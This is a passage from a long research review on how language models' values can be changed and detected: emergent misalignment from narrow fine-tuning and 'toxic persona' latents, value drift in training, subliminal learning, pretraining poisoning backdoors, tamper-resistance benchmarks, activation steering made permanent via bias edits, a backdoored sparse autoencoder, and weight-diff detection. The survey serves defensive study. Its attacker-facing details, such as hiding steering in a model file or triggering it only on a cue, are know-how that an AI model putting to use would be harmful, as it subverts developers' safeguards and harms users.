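Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 44 prompts likely to draw out misaligned answers, passed the middle-layer activations through their sparse autoencoder, and averaged each latent's activity over all the text. They then scored each latent by how much its average had increased after fine-tuning. They ranked the latents by this score, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept about a thousand near the top.

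To check which of these latents caused the bad behaviour, they steered the original GPT-4o with each one. They adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, then kept the ten latents that produced the most misalignment. The strongest was the "toxic persona" latent mentioned earlier, which had ranked tenth.

In ordinary text, this latent responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it responds to jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. When steered toward the latent, GPT-4o gave malicious answers that resembled those of a comically evil villain. Steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The change in this latent alone also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

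Their explanation is that the model learns many personas, some of them malicious, from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious persona lowers the loss by making the wrong answers in the fine-tuning set more likely, but it also brings out that persona's opinions on crime, power and other people.

Each training set raised a different mixture of the ten latents, so fine-tuning does more than switch on one evil character. Besides the toxic persona latent, the ten include several that respond to sarcasm or satire. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire latent did produce factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models behaved exactly like GPT-4o steered with any single latent.

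The amount of bad data needed depended on the subject. With the total fixed at 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. The toxic persona latent had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the models still scored zero for misalignment on the test questions. The internal shift can therefore begin well before it shows in the answers.

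Wang and colleagues also found that very little training seemed to reverse the misalignment. They fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model fine-tuned on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one fine-tuned on secure code, so the benign training may have suppressed the broad misalignment without removing its cause.

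### Replications and disputes

The link between persona latents and misalignment has also been found in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Steering a single latent made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction cut their rate of misaligned answers to as little as about 1%. Random latents from the same ranking had almost no effect, but only a fifth of the hand-picked ones worked, and a latent's place in the ranking did not predict the size of its effect.

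Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The difference in activations defined a subspace of a few directions. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the first subspace to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

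This is good evidence that the persona exists before fine-tuning, which then draws on it, but Nadaf's other results complicate this interpretation. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it did not separate the misalignment from the task. At the first training step, ordinary chat data pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more strongly than insecure code did. Nadaf also fine-tuned the model on Betley and colleagues' datasets. The security-course version, the control that had made their finding so striking, did not work as a control at this scale, since it produced at least as much misalignment as the insecure code (4.5 to 8.0% of answers against 1.8 to 5.2%).

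Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that a model that had simply taken on an evil persona should be evil on all prompts. Using the original model's activations, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned model tended to give more malicious answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Distance made no difference when they instead induced malice with a system prompt describing an evil character.

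The form of the data also mattered. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. In one model, the misalignment directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The cosine between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

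These findings are compatible with personas, since a persona could respond more strongly to prompts that resemble the training data. But they count against the idea that every bad dataset strengthens a single misalignment direction. Vetter and colleagues' datasets all pair a question with a subtly harmful answer, so their results may agree across subjects partly because the format is the same. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent active in models trained on insecure code, but those models also had the most unusual mixture of latents. A defender who monitors one direction derived from one kind of bad data could easily miss a model trained on another kind.

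The evidence for quick repair is weaker. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model alternately on good and bad financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model and protect it from further bad advice. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and further bad advice could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, but other researchers studying re-alignment ought to check their data for the same difference in length.

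*Knowingly Wrong* summarises a more worrying result from Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that benign fine-tuning can hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the harmful training data. This matters for deliberate attacks because a model that gave harmful advice to everyone would soon be taken out of service, but one that had also had benign training could pass the usual tests and still misbehave in the setting the attacker cares about.

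Narrow fine-tuning does badly on the selectivity test because it changes much else along with the chosen priority. It suits an attacker who wants general damage and has access to a fine-tuning service. Wang and colleagues point out that innocuous-looking wrong answers might get past filters meant to catch malicious data.

### How ordinary training sets values

Developers also change a model's values in their normal work, often without meaning to. After the initial training on raw text, they usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers labelled better and worse. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of models throughout both stages to see when the models' values changed.

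They assembled 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o judged how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. A model's value on a topic was the average of these judgements:

value on topic = (average probability of support, of neutrality, of opposition)

Drift is the change in one of these three numbers between two points in training. Bhatia and colleagues measured it from the models' written answers and did not look for the internal patterns behind those answers, so their results concern only expressed values.

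Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed these values in Llama and Qwen models trained on one of two popular datasets: WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers. With WildChat, the neutral share of a 3-billion-parameter Llama's answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. With Alpaca, the neutral share barely moved, and the supportive share rose by 15 points.

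The datasets lean the same way. Bhatia and colleagues classified 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. People use both to teach models to follow instructions, and neither exists to promote a view on immigration. An attacker who wanted to shift a model's politics could, in principle, supply a dataset that is useful for its stated purpose and leans in the chosen direction.

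Preference optimisation with two standard datasets seemed to have much less effect, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as minimal. That description somewhat understates the effect on climate change, where one algorithm raised support by 27 points and another by 20. The researchers attribute the generally small changes to the datasets, in which the better and worse answers tend to differ in style but hardly at all in the position they take.

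To test this, they built 9,453 prompts with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it, and then chose which to reward. The outcome now depended on the algorithm:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Support for immigration in the 3-billion-parameter Llama did not change when they rewarded support, and fell by only 2 points when they rewarded opposition. A weaker penalty allowed more drift.
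- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, compared with the starting model. Support rose by 53 points when they rewarded it. Rewarding opposition, which the model had rarely expressed before, moved it only part of the way.
- Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the comparison with the starting model and largely stops once the preferred answer leads by a fixed margin. Support rose by 15 points.

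Corrupted preference data is more dangerous under some training algorithms than others, and it is most effective when it pushes a model further in a direction the model already leans.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in much larger models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 research update, the team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the raw versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On a range of safety tests, the results were very close to those of the finished products, which had also gone through all the later training stages.

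Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that deleting bad examples from a supervised fine-tuning dataset, the obvious defence, often works surprisingly poorly. The team was studying traits that Gemini had picked up by accident, such as confusion about the date. Filtering is unlikely to work better when an attacker has tried to hide the bad examples.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

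A filter can only remove examples that look wrong, and some data carries a trait without looking wrong. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave one language model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal, such as owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student developed the same preference. Later work has passed on backdoors in the same way, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

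In Cloud and colleagues' experiments the trait passed only when teacher and student shared a base, meaning that both started from the same trained model. Their theoretical analysis suggests why, and a simple version needs only one training step. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its preference. Let *J* be the table of numbers that describes how the base model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. For any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by roughly *J*Δ. A student that starts from the base model and takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by:

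student's step = η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

To see whether this points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

Δ · (η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η |*J*Δ|²

The right-hand side contains a squared length, so it cannot be negative, which means the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. If the student starts from different weights, the same change has different effects on its outputs and the argument no longer applies. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains less formally that the student can link odd patterns in the numbers to the right preference only if its internal structures match the teacher's.

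Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute that a shared base is necessary. They used small models whose developers had released several versions, some with different starting weights and some with training data in a different order. For each pairing, they trained many students and counted those that favoured the target animal more than every control student did, which few should do by chance.

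| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

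So a shared base isn't strictly necessary, but without one the effect is usually tiny. In practice, an attacker still largely needs a shared base, as Cloud and colleagues described, and this condition is easy to meet because so many products start from the same few open-weight models.

Tang and colleagues also found a signal that a filter might catch. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These sequences still passed on 40 to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of chat models found that similar substitutions removed most of the effect, so filtering by number frequency would not be a dependable defence.

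The student may not acquire a value at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* observes that in the usual experiments the teacher loves the thing it passes on, so the results don't show whether the student has learned to love owls or only to think of them. Tang and colleagues did check that the student wasn't just producing the animal's name everywhere, and found a much stronger effect on questions about preferences. A better test would use a teacher that hates owls. If its students began to name owls as their favourite animal, they would have learned the concept but not the teacher's preference.

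### A backdoor from 250 documents

A developer who trains a model from scratch collects text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

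The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Including repeated runs and some variations in the amount of clean text, they trained 72 models. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

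The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200, but it did not work with 100. Training on more clean text gave no visible protection. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest model, so the same 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

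Planting a behaviour such as printing gibberish in response to a phrase does not change a model's values, because the model has not come to favour or refuse anything new. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it in a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. In another pretraining experiment, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, which is also not a change of values.

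The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues come closer to changing a model's values. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed and to refuse them otherwise, and ran some of the same tests on GPT-3.5-turbo. The model continued to refuse when the trigger was absent. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on the amount of clean data. This is a conditional change in what the model refuses, but it requires the attacker to control part of the fine-tuning data, which is much harder than publishing web pages. It is not yet known whether a few hundred web documents could plant such a change, or whether it would survive all the later training. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text after planting the language switch, the backdoor slowly weakened.

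In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, by contrast, misalignment appeared only when at least a quarter of the fine-tuning data (1,500 of 6,000 examples) was wrong. A plausible reason is that correct answers directly counteract a general change in disposition, while clean text almost never contains the trigger and so does little to remove the backdoor. If so, an attacker with little data would do better to plant a triggered change than a general one.

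### Resistance to tampering

An attacker who has a copy of a model's weights controls all of the data used to train it further. Several groups have tried to build models that keep refusing harmful requests even then. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic test of these defences, subjects 21 open-weight models to nine forms of tampering. Eight involve fine-tuning. Two of these use harmless data, because even well-meant training can weaken refusals. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs.

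Researchers tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some models looked dangerous because they no longer refused, but they had lost the ability to give useful help. The researchers scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether an answer complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it was.

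At least one attack worked on each of the 21 models, and every model's worst score was above 0.74. The most damaging method was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect. Between the Llama and Qwen families, it appeared to help in one and hurt in the other.

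Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering, for instance by simulating attacks during training. They failed along with the rest. Hossain and colleagues conclude that current defences of this type largely do not withstand a determined search for the right attack. They also cite a review that found developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers break the best of them within several hundred.

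These scores concern only refusal. Nobody has shown that a model's honesty or political leanings would be as easy to overwrite, though the results on emergent misalignment give little reason to think they would be harder.

Another approach is to remove dangerous knowledge, so that a model without refusals could give little dangerous help. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) tested methods for making models unlearn such knowledge and could undo the best of these methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. They also found that how well a model resists tampering helps predict how well it resists attacks that use only prompts, so tampering tests are useful even to developers who never release their models' weights.

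A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen the customer's data, mix in safety examples during training and repair the model afterwards. If anyone can download the model, the developer has to build the defence into the weights before release.

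## Altering activations while the model runs

Someone who controls the software that runs a model can leave its weights alone and alter its activations as it computes them.

### Flipping a disposition with one vector

The usual method, steering, adds a vector to the activations at a chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *a* *v*

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the direction of some property, and the number *a* sets how far to push *h* along *v* and which way. An attacker can find *v* by subtracting mean activations, as described earlier.

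Two dimensions are enough to see what happens. Let *h* = (1, 2) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that a positive reading along *v* means goodwill toward the user and a negative one means hostility. The reading is the inner product:

(1 × 0.6) + (2 × 0.8) = 2.2

With *a* = −3, the activation moves to:

*h*′ = (1 − 1.8, 2 − 2.4) = (−0.8, −0.4)

The new reading is (−0.8 × 0.6) + (−0.4 × 0.8) = −0.8. It has fallen by 3, because *v* has length 1, and is now negative. If later layers respond to the sign, the disposition has flipped. The reading at right angles to *v*, along (0.8, −0.6), stays at −0.4. Steering can therefore, in principle, change one property without changing others. In a real model, the directions of other properties are rarely at exact right angles to *v*, so the readings along them usually shift too.

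A fixed push won't flip every input. An activation with a reading of 5 would end up at 2, which is still positive, and a push large enough to flip it would send the others much further than necessary. An attacker can avoid this by calculating a separate push for each activation, so that every reading lands on the same target *t*:

*h*′ = *h* + (*t* − *v* · *h*) *v*

### Making the change permanent

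Many layers in neural networks multiply their input by a weight matrix *W* and then add a stored list of numbers *b*, the bias. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a steering vector to the result amounts to changing the bias:

*Wh* + *b* + *a* *v* = *Wh* + (*b* + *a* *v*)

An attacker can therefore calculate *b* + *a* *v* once, save it in the model file and remove the altered software. Every later copy of the file contains the change, but a defender can now find it by comparing the file with a trusted original.

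*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) seems to contradict this by stating that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", but the disagreement is probably only about what counts as a weight. A bias can add the same vector for every input, whereas a matrix cannot, because it multiplies its input. Some language models, including the Llama family, have no bias at the relevant points, so an attacker would have to add one to the model file and make sure that the software reads it.

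Removing a direction is easier to make permanent, because it needs no bias. For a direction *d* of length 1, the edited matrix is:

*W*′ = *W* − *d* *d*ᵀ*W*

This matrix no longer writes anything along *d*. An attacker would have to edit every matrix that writes to the model's running total to keep *d* out of it entirely.

A stored bias is also less selective than run-time steering because it applies to every token, while steering software can add a vector only at chosen tokens. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect steering, the software adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt. An attacker's software could similarly add a vector only when a trigger appears.

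### Access and side effects

An attacker must be able to read activations to build the vector, and change them to apply it. Anyone can do both with an open-weight model. With a hosted model, the attacker must control the server, the software library that runs the model, or a component that the library loads.

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier attacks in which malicious steering vectors broke through models' safeguards.

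Steering a model can also make it less accurate on general questions. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) predicts that the steered behaviour should grow in proportion to the size of the steering vector, while the model's chance of answering general questions correctly should fall with the square of that size. Doubling the vector would then double the shift in behaviour but quadruple the loss of accuracy. Small vectors do little damage to accuracy, which suits an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. The theory covers steering in either direction, and the experiments included pushing a safety-trained model toward harmful and racist behaviour.

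Steering can make a model's answers much less coherent and relevant. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, from double spacing to power seeking, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering and roughly 80 with prompting. As steering strength increased, the behaviour became stronger and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. These averages cover all trials, so a carefully chosen strength would probably do less damage.

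Steering was worst at making the model imitate public figures such as Marie Curie, which takes knowledge that a single vector is unlikely to supply. It did slightly better than prompting on misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, scoring an average of 71.3 against 69.4. This is worrying for defenders because these are the behaviours an attacker would probably want.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a vector built from a narrow task can produce broad misalignment, much as narrow fine-tuning does. The harmful answers were more coherent and easier to act on than those from fine-tuned models, so poor fluency is not a dependable warning sign. Severity and stability varied considerably between models.

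### Steering between two moral theories

Most steering experiments push a model toward or away from a trait. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) instead tried to set the balance between utilitarianism, which judges actions by their overall consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. They used three fairly old, small chat models (Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B-Chat).

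Yuan and colleagues looked for places where processing related to the two theories first overlaps and then splits. An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel, and probes could predict moral labels for both theories from the outputs of some heads. The MLP that follows contains units more closely associated with one theory than the other. The researchers cut the signal from the shared heads to the units associated with the unwanted theory and left the other connections alone.

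The test of this effect used 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. For each one, the model had to give a verdict and then a one-sentence reason beginning "From a", followed by the name of a moral theory. The score is the probability that the model names utilitarianism rather than deontology.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered toward utilitarianism | Steered toward deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
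| Vicuna | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

Steering toward deontology worked on all three models. Steering Vicuna toward utilitarianism made it name utilitarianism about 20 points less often, according to the table, although Yuan and colleagues describe this response as milder.

For finer control, they extracted one direction per theory and calculated a separate push for each activation, so that the difference between the two readings matched a requested mix. This is the targeted version of the formula above, with two directions instead of one. On Llama, the result was within five points of the request at all eleven settings. The largest miss was 14 points on Vicuna and 20 on Yi. Stating the desired weights in the prompt was much less accurate, with misses of up to 30 points on Llama.

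These scores measure which theory the model names, not whether it approves of the action. People who read 100 of the reasons from each of two models agreed that the reason fitted the named theory in 81% of cases for Llama and 85% for Vicuna. In a supplementary test that came closer to measuring priorities, Yuan and colleagues asked Llama whether individual rights or overall welfare should come first in general. It chose welfare in 88.1% of answers when they set utilitarianism to 80%, and in 13.3% when they set it to 20%. It is still unclear whether the model would also judge particular dilemmas differently.

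Scores for mathematics, trivia and translation mostly stayed stable under steering, with clear drops only near the deontological extreme on Vicuna and Yi. GPT-4o rated the steered text between 4.08 and 4.98 out of 5 for coherence and fluency, but without ratings of the unsteered text it is hard to tell how much steering affected either. Under the simpler all-or-nothing steering, Yi failed to follow the answer format 15.2% of the time when steered toward utilitarianism and 11.3% in the other direction, while Llama failed about 1% of the time. The finer method also slowed Llama from 2.3 to 3.6 milliseconds per token, which an operator who tracks speed might notice.

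Yuan and colleagues call the method localised, and it does leave most of each layer unchanged. But they found shared heads in 25 of Llama's 32 layers, and on average about a fifth of the MLP units in a layer were specific to utilitarianism and another fifth to deontology. These results don't suggest that the model stores its moral outlook in one small place.

### A backdoor in an interpretability tool

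An attacker who doesn't control the running software can still steer the model by persuading the operator to install a component that does it. One such component is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which converts activations into a few active latents and then rebuilds the activations from those latents. Researchers can run an SAE beside the model if they only want to read the latents, but to turn a latent up or down they insert the SAE into the computation, so the later layers receive the rebuilt activations instead of the originals. Many researchers who do this download an SAE that someone else trained.

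Ahlers and colleagues showed that a tampered SAE can carry a backdoor into an otherwise unaltered model. An SAE has an encoder *E*, which turns an activation into latents, and a decoder, a matrix *D* and a bias *c*, which turns the latents back into an activation:

*z* = *E*(*h*)

rebuilt *h* = *Dz* + *c*

They froze the language model and the encoder, and trained only *D* and *c*. For any given activation, the latents *z* are therefore exactly what they were before. If Δ marks the change made by training, the later layers receive something different:

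change in rebuilt *h* = (Δ*D*) *z* + Δ*c*

This is also steering, because the second term adds a constant vector to the activation and the first adds a vector that depends on which latents are active. Someone who inspects the latents for a given activation will see the same concepts at the same strengths as before, but those concepts now affect the model differently.

To train the decoder, Ahlers and colleagues first gave the unmodified model programming tasks and told it to include a harmless line that prints "Hello World" in its answers. They then trained the decoder so that the model, with the SAE inserted, would give those answers without being told to add the line. The training used only 25 tasks, each with ten phrasings of the instruction. They repeated this at each layer of three models and tested each trained decoder on 139 other tasks. Neither the unmodified models nor the models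 with the original SAEs added the line.

| Model | Layers tested | Lowest insertion rate | Median | Highest | Median rate at which the line also ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 34 | 84.2% | 92.4% | 98.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 66.9% | 87.8% | 95.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 50.4% | 88.1% | 97.8% | 70.1% |

The attack worked best in early layers on Gemma and Llama and in middle layers on Qwen. Its success rate could differ sharply between neighbouring layers. On Qwen, one layer gave 66.9% and the next gave 91.4%.

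Ahlers and colleagues also compared the tampered SAEs with the originals on standard quality measures at nine selected layers. The number of active latents was practically unchanged because the encoder was frozen. Reconstruction error rose by at most 0.5% on Gemma, 2.8% on Llama and 4.2% on Qwen. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's ability to predict text survives when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. It changed by about half a point or less on Gemma and Llama. On Qwen it fell by 1.1, 3.7 and 16.3 points at the three layers tested, and anyone who has the original SAE for comparison should be able to see the 16.3-point drop. Scores for how selectively a user can intervene on latents hardly changed.

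The tampering did not make the models noticeably worse at programming than the original SAEs had. But on Llama, the original SAE had already cut the median share of tasks solved from 67.6% to 20.1%. Few people would keep such a component in a working product, so the Llama result is better evidence that an attack is possible than that one is likely.

Ahlers and colleagues also tried to make the insertion depend on a cue in the prompt. When they altered activations at one early layer of Gemma, the model added the line in 98.6% of tasks with the cue and never without it. But across all layers, the median share of tasks on which a model behaved as intended both with and without the cue was only 9 to 14%, depending on the model.

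The backdoor inserted code and, like the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, did not alter values. To alter values the same way, a decoder at a single layer would have to change a disposition across many topics, each with a different right answer, instead of producing the same short string. This is plausible because the steering experiments show that a vector at one layer can shift broad dispositions, but nobody has yet trained such a shift into an SAE and checked it with close cases and factual questions, as Ji did with small networks. The attacker would also need suitable training answers. Ahlers and colleagues got theirs by asking the target model, but a safety-trained model might refuse to write answers that express malicious values. The operator would also have to leave the SAE in the computation during normal use, because an SAE that only reads activations cannot change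 what the model does.

### The AI alignment paradox

If steering works by pushing activations from "good" to "bad", a model that separates the two more cleanly may be easier to steer this way. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column by West and Aydin in Communications of the ACM that first circulated in 2024, warns more generally that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for others to reverse those values.

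1. Knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad, so alignment training sharpens the model's internal distinction between them.
2. As the distinction sharpens, it comes apart from everything else the model represents, and a single steering vector captures it more accurately.
3. The more accurately a vector captures the distinction, the more easily an attacker can reverse the model's behaviour by adding or subtracting the vector, without changing anything else.
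4. Attackers can reach the activations, or can exploit the distinction in some other way.

The steering studies leave open whether alignment training sharpens the distinction, because they mostly compare different behaviours within finished models rather than the same model before and after alignment. The indirect evidence comes from fine-tuning and does not favour the paradox. Wang and colleagues found that safety training did not make GPT-4o easier to misalign, and Hossain and colleagues found no consistent difference between raw models and assistants. If better alignment made models easier to subvert in general, the more aligned versions should have done worse in both studies.

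Models also probably don't represent good and bad separately from other properties. Cho and colleagues found moral goodness mixed up with grammar and price. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, observe that vectors built from averages pick up unrelated concepts and noise, and that a few tokens can dominate them. Better methods may find a cleaner direction, but an attacker using cruder ones will alter other properties too.

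The claim that separation makes steering easier has the most evidence behind it, and the evidence conflicts. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models on 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured separation as a signal-to-noise ratio:

separation = (distance between the two means)² / (variance of good examples + variance of bad examples)

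They measured steerability by how fast the odds of the desired answer rose as they increased the steering strength. Steerability correlated with separation at 0.76, and at 0.74 after controlling for differences between layers or between datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that better-separated behaviours showed larger effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction. But Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) across their 50 behaviours.

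The studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Bas and Novak used the raw difference between the two groups' means and ignored the spread within each group. Suppose that, for each of two behaviours, the group means are 2 units apart, but the group variances add up to 1 for the first behaviour and 16 for the second. The raw difference is the same, but the signal-to-noise ratio is 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Bas and Novak also judged free-form text, whereas Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the odds of multiple-choice answers. A vector could shift those odds smoothly and still turn a written answer into nonsense. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test fluency, and they acknowledge that stronger separation might improve steering while making the text worse.

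Even the high correlation shows only that some behaviours are easier to steer than others. West and Aydin need evidence that a better-aligned model is easier to steer than a worse-aligned one. The correlation could also reflect a common cause.

Changing the sign of a steering vector also does not cleanly reverse a model's values. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering moved between 29% and 43% of samples opposite to the intended direction. Utilitarian steering failed similarly on Vicuna. Together with the losses in coherence and relevance, these failures count heavily against the idea that an attacker can invert a model's values without affecting anything else. An attacker who only wants to raise the average rate of bad answers can tolerate these problems.

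West and Aydin concede that outsiders usually cannot change the activations of the most popular models, so they offer two other routes. The first is the jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, which they expect to work better on a model that distinguishes good from bad more sharply. The second uses another model to rewrite the first one's answers. The attacker asks a well-aligned model to correct biased texts, which it does readily, and then trains the other model to reverse the corrections. Better corrections make better training data. This may be the most convincing version of the paradox because it needs no access to the model's internals, but for the same reason it leaves the model's value representations unchanged.

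Developers could hardly escape the paradox by blurring a model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests, because a model that cannot tell them apart cannot refuse the harmful ones. Attackers also have no need to invert a model that already does what they want. West and Aydin could reply that attackers want the most capable models, which also tend to be the ones that companies align most carefully. The distinction also helps defenders, who can steer a misaligned model back toward aligned behavior, as Wang and colleagues did with the "toxic persona" latent.

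A narrower version of the warning is better supported. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that their measure could help malicious users find the representations that are easiest to steer, since it needs only activations from contrasting examples, not trial attacks. To test the paradox itself, researchers could save copies of a model throughout alignment training, measure the separation in each, and find how large a push reverses its behaviour for the same loss of fluency. If the paradox holds, the push should shrink as alignment improves.

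## Detecting a change by comparison with the original model

A defender who has a copy of the original model known to be unaltered can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and study only the difference. The defender then doesn't have to judge which of several billion weights look wrong. However, the comparison misses anything the two models share, such as a backdoor that an attacker planted by poisoning the web text used to train the original.

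### Comparing stored weights

The simplest comparison uses a checksum and requires no understanding of what the weights do. A checksum is a short number computed from every byte of a file, so changing even one weight almost certainly changes it. A company that runs a downloaded model exactly as the developer released it can compare its copy's checksum with the developer's. This would detect even an edit to two numbers, such as Ji's.

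Checksums are no help once a company has changed the model itself. Fine-tuning it for a particular job can alter nearly every weight, and so can rounding the weights to fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The auditor then knows that the files differ and has to work out whether they differ in a suspicious way. The starting point is a subtraction, matrix by matrix:

Δ*W* = *W* of the suspect − *W* of the original

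Microsoft advises checking how the changes are spread across the model's weights. It says ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes over many weights, whereas an implanted neuron usually shows up as large changes to a handful of weight vectors, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP, and its weight vectors are the lists of weights applied to its input and output.

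Suppose a layer has 10,000 such vectors. Fine-tuning changes each of them by 0.01, and an attacker with a different copy changes eight of them by 0.35 and leaves the rest alone. The overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squares, is about 1 in both cases:

√(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1

√(8 × 0.35²) ≈ 0.99

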